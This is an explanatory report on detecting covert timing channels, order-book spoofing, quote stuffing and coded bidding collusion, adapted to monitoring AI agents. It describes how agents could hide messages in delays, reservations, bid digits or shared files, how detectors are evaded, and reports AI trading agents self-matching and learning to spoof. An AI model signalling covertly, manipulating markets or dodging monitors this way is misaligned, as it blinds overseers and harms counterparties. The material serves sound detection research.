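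Cyclone was also accurate during attacks. It missed fewer than two leaks per second in a medical database, where it raised thousands of correct alarms, and none in two other applications. Those channels carried about 9,000 to 2.4 million bits per second. In a slower attack on a web browser, at about 110 bits per second, Cyclone caught every stolen byte, while the one-way count caught 80 percent.

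Even so, 12 false alarms per second add up to about a million a day. More than 99.9 percent of Cyclone's alarms were correct during the attacks, but only because the attacks leaked data thousands of times per second. On a machine where covert channels are rare, nearly all the alarms would be false.

Both detectors ran on simulated processors and need hardware that ordinary chips lack. *Towards a Better Indicator for Cache Timing Channels* (2019) points out that CC-Hunter, for example, needs detailed information about which programs evict each other's data. CC-Hunter can also watch only two hardware units at a time. *Leveraging Cache Management Hardware for Practical Defense against Cache Timing Channel Attacks* (Yao, Fang and colleagues) proposes a defense that uses off-the-shelf hardware instead.

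Most detectors for existing machines use performance counters, which record totals such as cache misses and wrongly predicted branches. Harris and colleagues tested several on a browser attack, then added a harmless web page that called the same function as the attack. They measured accuracy as the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random innocent case, with 0.5 no better than guessing. On one processor, the extra page reduced a general-purpose detector's accuracy from 0.92 to 0.59. A detector trained on examples of the attack did better, but an operator would have to know the attack in advance. Lamster, Rauscher and colleagues write in *WaitWatcher & WaitGuard* that camouflaged attacks can bypass even state-of-the-art detectors based on performance counters. Their own detector relies on spurious wakeups, in which a waiting program resumes for no apparent reason.

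### What these tests require of AI agents

None of these error rates comes from language-model agents, whose delays depend heavily on what they are doing. Suppose 20 percent of an agent's actions are normally software tests, which take minutes, and the rest are file reads, which take seconds. If a difficult bug raises the share of tests to 60 percent, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is 0.4, above the 0.36 cutoff for web traffic, even though the agent is sending no hidden messages. An agent that checks a queue once a minute would likewise cause a false alarm on the regularity test.

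The baseline has to come from agents with the same model, tools and kind of task, working under similar server load. Where no close match exists, the analyst can predict each delay from those factors and test what is left over. However, an agent can control some of the factors. If it signals through the length of its answers, correcting for answer length removes the signal along with the innocent variation, so the tests are worth running both with and without that correction. Server load is safer to correct for, provided that the agents under suspicion cause little of it themselves.

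Collecting enough delays may be harder. An agent that acts every 30 seconds takes almost six hours to produce 700 delays and nearly 17 hours to produce 2,000. Many tasks end sooner, so the analyst would have to pool several runs, which makes sense only if their timing is comparable. The analysis should not count patterns that span the end of one run and the start of the next.

Long records are harder to test because entropy estimates assume that the process behaves the same way throughout, but servers are busier at noon than at midnight. The analyst can split the record by load, but this leaves shorter samples. *The role of hierarchical entropy analysis in the detection and time-scale determination* instead describes dividing the stream of delays to find the time scale at which a channel shows most clearly. Its evidence comes from simulated traffic.

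Variable delays also interfere with the agents' signals. *Hiding the Trees in the Forest*, a 2026 paper on network channels, describes timing channels as vulnerable to noise and congestion. When Cabuk and colleagues ran their channel over a congested network, the share of characters received correctly fell from 100 to 82 percent. Agents that communicate through a busy server would have to signal more slowly or use larger differences in delay. Larger differences are easier to detect, but a slower channel may finish sending a short message before the analyst has enough data.

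The thresholds for shared processors need a new baseline because agents compile code, search large collections of files and run software tests, often many at once, and these jobs could compete for hardware in bursts that the benchmark programs never produced. Whoever runs the physical machine usually controls the records of that competition, so a company that rents virtual machines for its agents may need the cloud provider to run the detection tests.

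## Testing order flow for spoofing and quote stuffing

Stock and futures exchanges timestamp every order and cancellation, and regulators can usually find out which account sent each one. Most computer systems lack such records. Investigators have used them to look for spoofing and quote stuffing, in which one trading program influences others through the order book. Courts have convicted some spoofers, so there are at least a few confirmed cases of spoofing.

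### How false orders move a price

An order book lists every standing offer to buy or sell an asset, with its price and quantity. The best bid is the highest price a buyer offers, and the best ask is the lowest price a seller offers. A trade happens when someone accepts a standing offer. Orders at the best price fill first, and among orders at the same price the oldest usually fills first. Traders can cancel an order at any time before it fills. The depth of the book is the quantity waiting near the best prices.

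Suppose the book holds 100 units to buy at $10.00 and 100 units to sell at $10.02, so buy orders make up 50 percent of the visible depth. A trader who wants to sell 50 units places false orders to buy 400 units at $10.00, behind the 100 already waiting. Buy orders now make up 500 of the 600 visible units, or 83 percent. Other programs treat this as demand and raise their bids to $10.01. The spoofer sells the 50 units at that price instead of $10.00 and cancels the 400. The main risk is that a large seller arrives before the spoofer cancels, which would leave the spoofer with unwanted units.

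Trading programs often summarize the two sides of the book as an imbalance, (B − A)/(B + A), where B is the quantity to buy and A the quantity to sell. In the example it rises from 0 to 0.67. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) measured how order flow varied with imbalance on Nasdaq in April 2023. For Apple, orders to buy immediately arrived 0.525 times per second when the imbalance was above 1/3 and 0.060 times per second when it was below −1/3. These orders were also smaller when the book was buy-heavy, so the number of shares bought per second rose less than fourfold. For Tesla, the arrival rate rose only from 0.53 to 0.77 per second.

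These are correlations, and a book may be buy-heavy because people really want the stock. The size of the predicted price change also varies between stocks. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose et al., 2026) estimated it from one day of Nasdaq data in June 2012. For Microsoft, an imbalance of 0.67 predicted a price rise in the next second of about a third of the distance from the midpoint to the best ask. For Apple, the predicted rise was close to zero. Microsoft's bid and ask were usually one cent apart, the smallest step allowed, while Apple's were several cents apart. A monitor with limited time should therefore start with the stocks where other programs react most strongly to displayed orders, since false orders achieve little elsewhere.

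### What counts as proof of intent

Under US law, a trader spoofs by placing a bid or offer with the "intent to cancel" it before it fills. The government must show that the trader had this intent when placing the order, because cancelling after a change of mind is legal. Thomson Reuters' legal guide *Spoofing* (2019) notes that many legitimate strategies involve cancelling orders and that most orders go unfilled. In criminal cases, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the trader spoofed knowingly. Under guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, recklessness is not enough to establish spoofing.

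Michael Coscia was the first trader the US government prosecuted for spoofing, according to WatersTechnology's *Spoofing*, and a jury convicted him in 2015. The UK regulator reconstructed one episode, which lasted 0.6 seconds. Coscia's large sell orders pushed the price down until his small buy order filled. He immediately replaced them with large buy orders, which pushed the price up, and sold at the higher price.

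On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36 percent of Coscia's small orders filled, compared with 0.08 percent of his large ones. The programmer who wrote his software testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys. The software cancelled the large orders if any part of one filled, whereas a trader who wanted to buy would have welcomed a partial fill.

Navinder Sarao, who traded US stock-index futures from London, pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016. His software kept large sell orders a few price levels above the best ask and moved them whenever the market moved, so they stayed visible but were rarely filled. In an email to a programmer, he complained that he was losing money because other traders kept filling the spoof orders.

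In both cases, the trading pattern made innocent explanations unlikely, and evidence about the software's purpose helped establish intent. When a trading algorithm learns for itself, the pattern may be the only evidence.

### Algorithms that learn to spoof

Cartea and colleagues studied a market-making algorithm, which offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. The algorithm has no explicit "spoof" action. Each period it chooses among ordinary orders to maximize expected wealth minus a penalty for holding too much or too little of the asset. They derived conditions under which its best strategy is to place a large order on one side of the book and then a real order on the other.

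Cartea and colleagues found that every Nasdaq stock they examined met the conditions for spoofing over some range of the inventory penalty. The lower the penalty, the more often the best strategy involved spoofing. A narrower gap between bid and ask made spoofing less attractive, and it was never profitable when there was no gap. When two market makers' algorithms learned while trading against each other, they also learned to exploit each other's false orders. These results apply to any algorithm that finds the best strategy in the model, but they don't show how often real trading algorithms find it.

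Such a strategy doesn't fit the legal definition of spoofing well, because nobody asked for decoy orders and no email mentions them. In some situations, the algorithm's expected profit is higher if the large order fills, because it could resell quickly at a higher price, so "intent to cancel" would be the wrong description.

An alternative is to measure how much the strategy gains from other traders' reactions. Nandi and colleagues do this in their simulated exchange by running the same strategy twice with the same random events. In one run, prices respond to the order-book imbalance, and in the other they don't:

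D = final wealth with the response − final wealth without it

If a strategy ends with 120 in the first run and 20 in the second, D is 100. Nandi and colleagues stress that D is not a legal test, and that a strategy can have a positive D and still lose money. An honest strategy can also benefit from the response by luck, so the analyst should compare the suspect's D with those of honest strategies. The analyst needs a copy of the suspect algorithm, which is often easier to get if it is one of a company's own AI agents than if it is a rival's trading program.

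The evidence on whether AI agents spoof without being told to is mixed. *The Agentic Regulator*, a 2025 review, concludes from simulations that spoofing by trading agents "arises often". In one simulation, a program that used trial and error to maximize profit learned to spoof once it could place and cancel orders. Nandi and colleagues gave legitimate trading tasks to two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 1,680 sessions. The surveillance rules raised no alerts for spoofing, only for self-matches, in which an agent trades with its own standing order.

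These results are compatible, because the program in the earlier simulation could learn from its profits, while the language models made only 12 decisions per session and were not trained on the results. Their good record is weak evidence about how agents trained on trading profits would behave.

Some of the zeros in this experiment are also uninformative. Without any controls or a reminder about conduct, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. With controls that rejected self-trading orders, the number was necessarily zero, whether or not Sonnet attempted any. A monitor should therefore examine attempted orders as well as those that reached the market.

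### Why cancellation rates flag honest traders

The simplest screen for spoofing measures the share of its orders that a trader cancels. Suppose a market maker updates its bid and its ask 200 times in an hour to keep up with the price. It places 400 orders, of which 8 fill, so it cancels 98 percent. A spoofer places 20 real orders, all of which fill, and 80 false ones, which it cancels. Its cancellation rate is 80 percent, so any threshold that flags the spoofer also flags the market maker.

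Real markets, like the market maker, have many more cancellations than trades. At Nasdaq, the number of cancellations per trade rose from 26 to 32 after technology upgrades, so cancellations made up about 97 percent of the two combined. A better test than counting cancellations is to look for a trader who displays a large order on one side, trades on the other side and then cancels the large order. This requires account identities, because a public order book might show that 400 units to buy disappeared just after somebody sold 50, but not whether the same trader did both.

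Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, looked for this sequence in 127 Canadian stocks between May 2010 and July 2011. Their data had an anonymous but consistent identifier for each trader and times to the nearest 10 milliseconds. They counted a buy order as suspected spoofing if it met six conditions:

- The trader eventually cancelled it.
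- Its price was above the best bid.
- The trader had placed an order to sell within the previous second.
- The buy order was larger than that sell order.
- The trader cancelled the buy order within a second after the sell order filled or the trader withdrew it.
- The trader bought nothing in the second when it placed the buy order.

The same rules apply in reverse to false sell orders. Only the first two conditions can be checked without trader identifiers. The average stock had 128 suspected spoofing orders per day, but the trader's order on the other side filled in only 5 of these cases. Either spoofing usually failed or many of the 128 orders were legitimate, and there were no confirmed cases to help determine which.

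Brogaard and colleagues found indirect support for their filters. In the five days after the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced legal action over market manipulation, suspected spoofing fell in Canadian stocks that also trade in the United States, relative to those that trade only in Canada. This drop would be hard to explain if the filters caught only routine market making, although nervous honest traders might also cancel fewer orders.

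Brogaard and colleagues also checked whether their spoofing measure was picking up market making instead. They defined market makers as traders that had orders on both sides of the book at the end of each minute and placed between 40 and 60 percent of their orders on the buy side. Days with more market making had better market quality, while spoofing was associated with larger price swings and higher trading costs, so they concluded that the two measures capture different behavior.

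Rules like these depend on how a particular market works. Sarao's orders were a few price levels from the best price, so they would not have met the second condition. Many of the orders in *Microstructure-based manipulation* (Lee, Eom and Park, 2013), the earliest large study of spoofing with account data, would not have met it either.

Lee and colleagues had the complete order and trade records of the Korea Exchange, with every account identified. They looked for orders that had little chance of filling but gave a false impression of the order book's balance. About half of these orders were connected to day trading. The spoofers made substantial extra profits and preferred volatile, low-priced stocks in smaller, less transparent companies.

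The Korean spoofers exploited a disclosure rule. According to *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020), until the end of 2001 the exchange published the total quantity of orders on each side of the book, but gave detailed quantities for only the five prices nearest the best bid and ask. A large order far from the current price could raise the published total with little risk of filling. In 2002, the exchange stopped publishing the totals and showed ten prices on each side instead of five. Lee and colleagues found that spoofing orders then became far less common.

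This is strong evidence about what the orders were for, because orders placed for other reasons should have continued after the exchange stopped showing the totals. The comparison isn't perfect, since the exchange changed the number of visible prices at the same time, but both changes affected only what other traders could observe. An operator of AI agents could run the same test deliberately by hiding one piece of information from the other agents and checking whether the suspicious actions stop.

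Account identities are only useful if they stay consistent. In 2023, South Korea's financial regulator announced that high-frequency algorithmic traders would have to register with the exchange, which would assign each a separate identifier. Someone who controls several accounts can still place the false order through one and the real order through another. To detect this, an analyst has to link accounts by ownership or test whether their orders coincide more often than chance would predict.

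### Training detectors on known cases

Handwritten rules find only the patterns someone thought to include, so researchers have also trained models to recognize manipulation. Do and Putniņš trained theirs on prosecuted cases. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) describes a similar project that used data from Chinese regulators to identify days on which spoofing had occurred. Prosecuted cases provide confirmed examples, which are otherwise scarce. But they are also the cases that existing surveillance caught, so a detector trained on them may miss what that surveillance misses.

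*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) presents a model that uses individual orders on cryptocurrency exchanges to predict the next price movement from each new order's size and its distance from the best price. The model can identify orders that could mislead other traders, but it cannot show whether the trader who placed them wanted them to fill.

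A manipulator may also adapt to the detector. Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, simulated this in an artificial market. They trained a detector to distinguish a simple spoofing strategy from an honest market maker. They then trained a second model to modify the spoofer's orders to evade the detector, and retrained the detector on the modified orders. They repeated the process three times and tested each version on 2,048 simulated markets.

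| Spoofing strategy | Effect on price | Profit | Catch rate before retraining | Catch rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 411 | – | 100% |
| First adaptation | 0.50 | 362 | 0.59% | 100% |
| Second adaptation | 0.30 | 310 | 0% | 100% |
| Third adaptation | 0.22 | 303 | 0% | 100% |
| Same trading without false orders | 0 | 324 | – | – |

Each adaptation made the current detector almost useless, even though it had just scored perfectly. A high catch rate on known cases is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will do against a manipulator who can study it.

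But evading detection made the manipulation less effective. By the third adaptation, the false orders moved the price little more than the honest market maker's orders, which scored 0.15 on the same scale. The second and third versions earned no more than a trader who placed no false orders. A detector can therefore be useful even if it catches nobody, because it can force manipulators into strategies that hardly work.

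It is unclear how far this result applies outside the simulation. The model that adapted the orders was designed to stay close to the original strategy, not to directly maximize profit, so a better-designed adaptation might have stayed effective. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also warns that the result does not rule out more sophisticated forms of spoofing. The detector's task was also unrealistically easy because it had to recognize only one kind of honest trader.

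*TradeGauntlet* tested detection with more varied honest traders. Two automated search methods found order schedules that got past the hand-written rules. A trained detector caught all 2,400 test sessions that used such schedules, but it also flagged 15 percent of a large, honest market maker's sessions. At one session per trading day, that firm would trigger a false alarm about every seven trading days.

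### Bursts of quotes

Quote stuffing works because every program that follows the market has to read the extra orders, and slower programs fall behind. The trader who sent the extra orders knows which ones to ignore. The CFTC's guidance counts placing or cancelling orders to overload a quotation system as a form of spoofing, so quote stuffing raises the same question of intent as other spoofing.

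*Quote Stuffing* (Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness, 2016) defines a quote-stuffing event as an intense, short-lived spike in quoting activity. Each stock needs its own baseline, because a busy minute for a small company's stock would be a quiet one for Apple's. If a stock averages 300 quote updates per minute with a standard deviation of 100, a rule that flags minutes at least 20 standard deviations above the mean has a threshold of 2,300 updates.

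In 2010, quote-stuffing events occurred on every trading day, and more than 74 percent of US-listed securities had at least one. During these events, trading was harder and more expensive, and prices were more volatile. The numbers of new and cancelled orders rose sharply, while individual orders became smaller and lasted less time.

The definition does not cover who sent the quotes or why, so it can screen for manipulation but cannot identify it by itself. Egginton and colleagues describe how several algorithms can produce a burst by "chasing" each other, as each updates its price in response to the others. The poorer trading conditions also do not prove that the bursts did harm, because surprising news can make prices volatile and cause every program to update its quotes at once. An analyst with account data could check whether one account started the burst and sent most of it, and whether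 that account then traded profitably while the others were slow.

The most famous suspected case of quote stuffing is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones stock index fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and recovered about 70 percent of the loss by the end of the day. The market-data firm Nanex suggested quote stuffing as a cause. CFTC and SEC staff attributed the crash to large sell orders in stock-index futures when volatility was high and buyers were few. Korsmo (2014), a law review article that draws on their reports, describes a market already under strain, with volatility triggering automatic slowdowns for numerous stocks on the New York Stock Exchange soon after 1 p.m.

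The joint report did not mention Sarao. Five years later, US prosecutors charged him with spoofing in the same futures market, including on the day of the crash. Investigators with extensive trading records can evidently explain a market-wide event and still miss a manipulator who was active at the time.

### Nasdaq's six data channels

In 2010, Nasdaq distributed its market data through six channels and assigned stocks to them by the first letter of their ticker symbols, with A and B in the first channel and C and D in the second. Ye, Yao and Gai (2013), in *The Externalities of High Frequency Trading*, realized that this arrangement could reveal quote stuffing. A flood of messages about one stock could slow the data for every other stock in its channel without directly affecting the other five channels. If traders were deliberately flooding particular channels, message traffic should be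 more correlated among stocks that share a channel than among stocks that don't.

The first letter of a ticker has little to do with a company's business. News about interest rates or oil should affect companies whose tickers start with B and C in much the same way, so such news cannot easily explain a pattern that follows the boundaries between channels.

The analysis covered 2,377 stocks over 55 trading days, from March 19 to June 7, 2010, with message counts for every minute. It had two steps:

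1. Predict each channel's traffic from the traffic of the whole market, and keep the difference between the actual and predicted values. If a channel normally carries a sixth of all messages, and the market has 6,000 in a particular minute, the prediction is 1,000. A channel that carries 1,400 messages in that minute has an excess of 400.
2. For each stock, estimate how strongly its own message count rises with the excess in each of the six channels. The estimate for stock i and channel j is γᵢⱼ.

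Ye and colleagues excluded each stock's own messages when calculating the traffic in its channel, so that the stock would not be partly compared with itself. They then averaged the estimates into a six-by-six table. The values were positive where a group of stocks was paired with its own channel, as expected if there is interference within channels.

The other 30 cells are a weaker check than they appear. The six channels together make up the whole market, so an excess in one must be matched by shortfalls in the others. If stocks move with their own channel, this alone pushes the other 30 values down.

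*Know Thy Model*, a blog post by a critic of the research, argues that the method produces false positives. Its author generated random message counts for six channels and ran the same regressions. There was no effect when all the stocks had the same average traffic. But when the author made a few stocks much busier and changed some of them every day, the regressions gave positive values along the diagonal, similar in size to those in the paper, even though the data contained no quote stuffing.

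The simulation result is a serious problem for the claim that the test identifies quote stuffing specifically, but the simulated data had a built-in channel effect. According to the post, the number of busy stocks in each channel was drawn at random for each day, so when a channel received a high number, many of its stocks were busy together. Stocks that became busy independently would not show this pattern. The simulation therefore shows that the test reacts to anything that makes stocks in the same channel busy on the same days, whether that is quote stuffing or something else.

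A permutation test could show whether the channel effect comes from busy days or from stocks on the same channel surging in the same minutes, which is closer to what quote stuffing would produce. The test shifts each stock's record by a different amount, up to 20 minutes within the same day. This preserves differences between busy and quiet days but breaks the minute-by-minute links between stocks. The effect would survive the shift if it came from busy days and mostly disappear if it came from surges in the same minutes.

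The analyst should also repeat the test without May 6, the day of the flash crash, because one extreme day among the 55 can strongly affect estimates of this kind.

Ye and colleagues supported the regression with two other tests. A discontinuity test uses the boundaries between channels, where tickers starting with B and C are neighbors in the alphabet but travel on separate channels. A difference-in-differences test compares changes over time in an affected group with changes in an unaffected one. For example, a company that changes its ticker may move to a new channel while its business stays the same. *Know Thy Model* simulates only the regression, so its results do not directly challenge these tests.

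Several innocent explanations remain possible. For example, two classes of shares in the same company usually have similar tickers and respond to the same news, so they share a channel for reasons unrelated to data traffic. Keeping only one class per company would be an easy check.

High-frequency traders also tend to behave alike. *Interactions among high-frequency traders* (Benos, Brugler and colleagues) found that their orders in the UK stock market moved together more than those of investment banks. *High frequency trading and co-movement in financial markets* (Malceniece, Malcenieks and Putniņš, 2018) found that high-frequency trading makes different stocks' returns move together more, and attributed about a third of the increase to faster spread of market-wide information. However, these effects should appear across all six channels, so they don't easily explain extra co-movement within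 each one.

The hardest alternative explanation to exclude is that a trading firm may use a separate computer for each data channel. If one of those computers restarts or has a software fault, the firm's quotes would change simultaneously for every stock in that channel. The pattern would follow the channel boundaries without anyone trying to slow down a competitor. Even a perfect version of the test can therefore show only that sharing a channel matters. To find out why, an investigator needs to know which accounts sent the messages.

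### Withdrawn offers and request floods among AI agents

AI agents can mislead each other with offers and reservations, much as spoofers do with orders. Suppose several agents share 100 graphics processors, and one of them reserves 80. The others see a shortage and pay to run their jobs elsewhere. The first agent then cancels the reservation and gets the capacity it actually wanted at a lower price.

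The timing of a cancellation is not enough evidence alone. An honest purchasing agent may ask three suppliers for offers, accept one and immediately decline the others because it needs only one supplier. In spoofing, unlike in this case, the false order is on the opposite side from the real one. A purchasing agent that pretends to sell, or reserves capacity that its assigned task could never use, deserves a closer look than one that declines a spare offer.

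The time limits in financial rules also need to change. Brogaard and colleagues required cancellation within one second, but a language-model agent may take 30 seconds to choose its next action. An analyst could instead count the agent's actions and check whether it cancels at its first or second opportunity after benefiting. Some tasks involve far more cancelled plans than others, so the baseline again has to come from similar tasks.

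Retries are a common innocent cause of request floods. When a service slows down, every agent that depends on it may resend its request, which slows the service further, much as trading algorithms can chase each other's quotes. Timing helps distinguish retries from a flood that caused the slowdown, because retries begin after the first errors or delays.

An operator of AI agents can also improve on Nasdaq's alphabetical channels by assigning agents to servers at random. Suppose eight agents are split evenly between two servers, which can be done in 35 ways. The analyst measures how closely each pair's behavior matches, then subtracts the average for pairs on different servers from the average for pairs on the same server. Random assignment makes all 35 divisions equally likely, so if sharing a server makes no difference, the actual division has a 1 in 35 chance of giving the largest result.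 Repeating the random assignment on later days adds evidence.

This test doesn't require a model of how innocent agents behave. Agents may run the same language model, work on similar tasks or react to the same news, but random assignment prevents these common causes from systematically favoring pairs on the same server.

Agents on the same server often slow down together for ordinary reasons, so comparing their speed is less revealing than comparing decisions that server load should not affect, such as which of four equally good suppliers each agent chooses. Even then, the analyst should check for timeouts, since a slow server could push all its agents toward whichever supplier responds fastest.

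Random assignment to servers also cannot detect signals that pass through something all the agents share. If all eight can write to the same file store, a note left there can reach agents on either server, and pairs on different servers may look as similar as pairs on the same server. The operator would also have to divide the agents between separate file stores, using a new random draw so that the effects of the servers and the stores can be distinguished.

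## Testing bids and prices for codes and collusion

Spoofing relies on orders that the trader doesn't want filled. A company can also send a message in a bid it is willing to honor, because changing the last few digits of a large bid costs almost nothing. Other colluding companies use no code, so the analyst has to compare their bids with what they would have bid if they were competing.

### Market numbers in spectrum bids

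The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sells licenses to use radio frequencies. Between August 1996 and January 1997 it auctioned 1,479 licenses, three for each of 493 numbered local markets. Bidding on all the licenses stayed open until a round passed with no new bids, and after each round the FCC published all the bids and the bidders' names. Bids were in whole dollars, so a company offering hundreds of thousands could choose the last three digits freely.

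*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how USWest used the last three digits of its bids against a rival, McLeod. Both wanted a license for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for a license in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the highest bid since round 24. McLeod had to bid $58,000 more than its previous bid to get Waterloo back, and it then bid on Rochester again. USWest responded by bidding $62,378 in Marshalltown, another of McLeod's markets, and bidding higher on Rochester, after which McLeod gave up Rochester.

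Cramton and Schwartz looked for retaliation first and examined the digits afterwards. Their program searched 23,157 bids for cases where a company entered a market it had ignored for ten rounds and outbid a rival that had just outbid it elsewhere. The company also had to still be bidding for the license it had lost. These conditions held for 559 bids after round 40. Cramton and Schwartz checked those bids by hand and found 37 bouts of retaliation, 23 with coded digits and 14 without.

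The retaliating company won the license it wanted in 12 of the 23 bouts with codes and 7 of the 14 without. The numbers are small, but the codes don't seem to have made much difference, probably because the rival could usually tell without them why it was being punished. A search for codes alone would have missed more than a third of the bouts.

The hand check was partly subjective. Cramton and Schwartz left out some cases where a rival gave in after a single bid because these could have been coincidences, so the count may omit the most effective signals. They also stress that their evidence is circumstantial.

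The effect of signaling on prices is hard to measure. Six of the 153 bidders signaled regularly, and they won about 40 percent of the spectrum, measured by population. On the two groups of licenses open to all bidders, they paid $2.50 per resident while the others paid $4.34. But the licenses they won through successful signals were not noticeably cheaper than similar ones. Companies may have retaliated mainly over the most contested licenses, where prices were already high, and the threat of retaliation may have lowered prices on other licenses.

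In 1997, the FCC moved to fine Mercury PCS $650,000. Mercury was one of the bidders that most often put coded messages in its bids. The FCC later made bidders choose from nine preset increases, so they could no longer freely choose the digits that carried the codes. Bidders can still retaliate against each other without a code under that rule.

### A last-digit test

Suppose an agent has made 200 bids, of which 45 end in 7 and the other 155 are spread evenly over the remaining nine digits. If all ten digits were equally likely, we would expect 20 bids for each. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

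χ² = (45 − 20)²/20 + 9 × (17.2 − 20)²/20 ≈ 31.2 + 3.5 = 34.7

Ten digits give 9 degrees of freedom, since the last count follows from the other nine. A value this high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 trials.

However, bidders rarely use all digits equally. Cramton and Schwartz ignored 1,551 bids ending in 1, although market 001 was Aberdeen, South Dakota, because they thought the bidders were probably trying to beat a rival's round number by a dollar. If these bids ended in 001, as a reference to Aberdeen would, there were far more of them than the roughly 23 expected if all endings were equally likely. Another bidder, NorthCoast, ended many of its bids in 011 as a kind of signature.

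A better null model uses the agent's own bidding habits. If 20 percent of its bids end in 7 when it has no rivals, the expected count for 7 is 40 instead of 20, and the expected count for each other digit is 17.8. The chi-square then falls from 34.7 to 0.8, which is no evidence of signaling.

Even an unusual ending that survives this correction may not be a message, and the test would miss a code that uses all digits equally. Checking whether the endings refer to something relevant is more informative. In the FCC auction, 493 of the 1,000 possible three-digit endings matched a market number, so a match with any market at all means little. If each bidder was competing with its rival over three markets, a random ending would have a 3 in 1,000 chance of matching one of them, which would still produce about 69 accidental matches in 23,157 bids.

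A permutation test can account for these accidental matches. The analyst shuffles each bidder's endings among its own bids and recounts the matches. Shuffling keeps how often each bidder uses each ending but breaks any connection between an ending and the rival it might be meant for.

### Fares that nobody could buy yet

US airlines distribute their fares through a shared database run by the Airline Tariff Publishing Company. In the late 1980s, an airline could attach a "first ticket date" to a fare, the earliest day anyone could buy it. The airline could therefore announce an increase two weeks ahead, see whether competitors announced the same one, and withdraw it if they didn't, without losing any customers.

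In December 1992, the government sued eight airlines and the publishing company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement*. The government alleged that they had fixed prices from at least April 1988 to May 1990 by raising fares, eliminating discounts and setting restrictions. The case was settled without a trial. The judgment proposed in the Federal Register (1994) would stop the publishing company from distributing first ticket dates, among other information.

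An analyst could have tested this channel by counting the fares that airlines withdrew before travelers could buy them, since only competitors had a chance to respond to these fares. An airline might also cancel a planned increase because fuel became cheaper, so the analyst would compare only days with similar costs and check whether airlines canceled increases more often when competitors had failed to match them.

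Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect, and found that fares fell in response to the investigation. This suggests the airlines' conduct had kept fares high. But airlines under investigation have other reasons to be careful, so the fall doesn't show how much the database had contributed to the high fares.

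Government lawyers raised the concern again at the trial over JetBlue's attempt to buy Spirit Airlines, according to Air Freight News. They described "flashing", in which an airline updates a fare in the shared system and quickly cancels it to alert its competitors.

### The missing odd eighths

When stocks traded in eighths of a dollar, NASDAQ dealers often avoided half of the available prices. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found almost no quotes ending in 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8 for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks. If dealers use only even eighths, the gap between the best bid and the best ask is at least 25 cents. A dealer who buys 1,000 shares at the bid and sells them at the ask then earns at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap were one eighth.

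A digit test would easily detect this pattern but would not show its cause. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, show that with a minimum price step, competition between dealers doesn't necessarily reduce the gap between bid and ask prices to the dealers' costs. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes the pattern to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a chosen dealer even if another dealer quoted the best price first. A dealer therefore gains little by quoting a better price.

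Sudden changes in quoting are harder to explain by market structure. Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, studied 67 stocks whose dealers began using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. The dealers often switched within a day, and the gap between bid and ask changed dramatically at the same time. The structure of the market did not change that quickly, although there might have been news about an individual stock.

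Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) tested whether dealers avoided odd prices because they feared retaliation. If so, dealers should use odd prices more often when they are anonymous. Odd prices were more common in quotes on electronic networks that hid the trader's identity. This supports the retaliation explanation, though some of the anonymous quotes may have come from investors who had no reason to follow the dealers' habit.

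An operator of AI agents could run a cleaner version of this test by hiding the agents' names in randomly chosen rounds. A rounding habit should continue in those rounds, while an arrangement that relies on punishing individual agents should weaken.

### Thursday price rises in Perth

Companies can also coordinate through the whole price and its timing. Petrol stations in Perth, Western Australia, must send the next day's prices to the government by 2 p.m. and keep them fixed for 24 hours. The government publishes every price online. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) analyzed 1.6 million of these prices from 2001 to 2015. Stations typically raised the price by about 11 cents per liter in one day, then cut it a little each day until the next rise.

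Before April 2009, the rises came on different days of the week. By 2012, the large retailers nearly always raised prices on Thursdays and usually cut them by exactly 2 cents on each of the other days. The average margin over the wholesale price rose from 4.85 cents before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins also grew in other Australian cities, but Perth's grew by 1.00 to 3.49 cents more, depending on the period and method.

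BP led the change. In most weeks, some of its stations raised prices on Wednesday, a day before its competitors, so those stations charged more until the others followed. Occasionally all of BP's stations waited until Thursday. When this happened in mid-2010, Caltex also raised prices on Thursday, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday. The next two times, Coles and Woolworths raised prices on Thursday too. BP gradually used fewer stations to lead, and in August 2012 it stopped leading.

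Byrne and de Roos interpret the skipped Wednesdays as experiments to test whether competitors would coordinate without a leader. Wholesale costs and other economic conditions did not predict when they happened. This is better evidence of signaling than simultaneous price rises, because BP gave up sales to lead and its competitors' responses changed over time. But the researchers identified only six such experiments, and did so after looking at the data. To test agents for the same behavior, an analyst should define a break in the pattern beforehand and compare competitors' next moves with their moves in ordinary weeks.

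Byrne says in UNSW Business School's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* that coordination took much longer in Melbourne than in Perth, with a dispute between Melbourne retailers lasting almost five years. Perth's limit of one price per day left retailers less to bargain over. The rule was meant to help drivers compare prices, but it may also have made coordination easier.

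### Unusually stable prices

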